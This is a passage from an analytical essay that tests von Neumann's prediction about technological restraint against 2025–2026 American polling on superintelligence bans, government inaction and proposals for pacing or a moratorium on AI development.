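Both polls came soon after Amodei's essay, so the publicity may have affected the answers. But a poll from a year earlier had found similar caution. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it was proven safe and controllable. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent opposed it permanently and 34 per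 cent opposed it until there was such proof. Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute.

The institute's results need more caution than AP-NORC's, partly because the question did not mention what people would give up by waiting for proof of safety, which made it easy to agree. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also claimed that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development, and he seems to have counted everyone else, whatever their reasons. The Future of Life Institute's (2025) longer analysis of the poll reported that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe, but that a majority still expected someone to build superhuman AI. Many Americans apparently share von Neumann's prediction about restraint even though they want more of it.

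Americans have not turned against invention either. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation. Slightly fewer said the same about competing with China, while about eight in ten said it about keeping AI under human control. At least in the United States, slowing a technology does not seem contrary to the values of the age. However, people who say AI is moving too fast may change their minds if slowing it means higher prices or delays to new medical treatments.

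Von Neumann was thinking of scientific inquiry as well as public opinion, and his objection is stronger when applied to inquiry. A ban on studying better algorithms limits the questions researchers can ask, whereas a rule that makes companies wait before using a new model does not. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and include it only because they think their agreement would fail without it. A scientist could therefore support a slowdown and still find the research ban hard to reconcile with the values of the profession.

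Von Neumann's prediction that people would probably not heed advice to restrain technology has held up fairly well so far. Anthropic has delayed its own work by some weeks, but by early December 2026 neither the American nor the Chinese government had limited how fast companies could improve AI. The reasons they gave concerned their rivalry with each other more than the ethos of the age. Rivalry is part of his argument about enforcement, so his forecast may have been right mainly for a reason he considered less important.

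### Restraint before a disaster

Von Neumann conceded that people might prohibit technology if the disasters they feared had already happened. Today's calls for restraint do not contradict this, because he was predicting when people would impose a ban, not when they would ask for one. People had asked for restraint before he wrote; the Bishop of Ripon called for a halt to research in 1927.

They do raise doubts about the rest of his exception, which requires people to be completely disillusioned with technological civilisation. The 2025 statement begins by saying that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", and Amodei, who runs a company that builds AI, called for a slower pace after an attack that hurt nobody. People can evidently want to restrain one technology and still be enthusiastic about technology in general.

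A law that made companies wait between models would not refute von Neumann, since it would not be a prohibition. A binding international ban on superintelligence, adopted before a major disaster, would be a clear counterexample. If he was right, such a ban could come only after the harm it was supposed to prevent, and never if that harm was human extinction. His exception for disasters would then be a reason to keep looking hard for ways to prove him wrong.

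### What the essay can and cannot support

Critics of a permanent ban on superintelligence can fairly cite von Neumann on cheating and on the need for worldwide enforcement, since Scher and colleagues accept both points. His warning against looking for an automatically safe course applies equally to people who expect a single treaty to make AI safe and to Zuckerberg and Huang, who trusted companies' incentives.

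The essay gives much less support to arguments against pacing or a short moratorium, because it discusses neither and only predicts that people will ignore advice to hold back.

Von Neumann helped to invent the computer, but he is also a poor authority on losing control of AI. His passage on automation, reprinted with a blogger's notes in *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), is about machines that perform millions of "regulated, preplanned actions per second". The dangers he foresaw came from how people would use their machines, and he did not consider machines that pursue goals their makers never intended. Wiener addressed that problem in 1960, three years after von Neumann's death.

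A government would be following von Neumann's advice about small decisions fairly closely if it tested each new generation of models and let companies continue only when the results were good enough.
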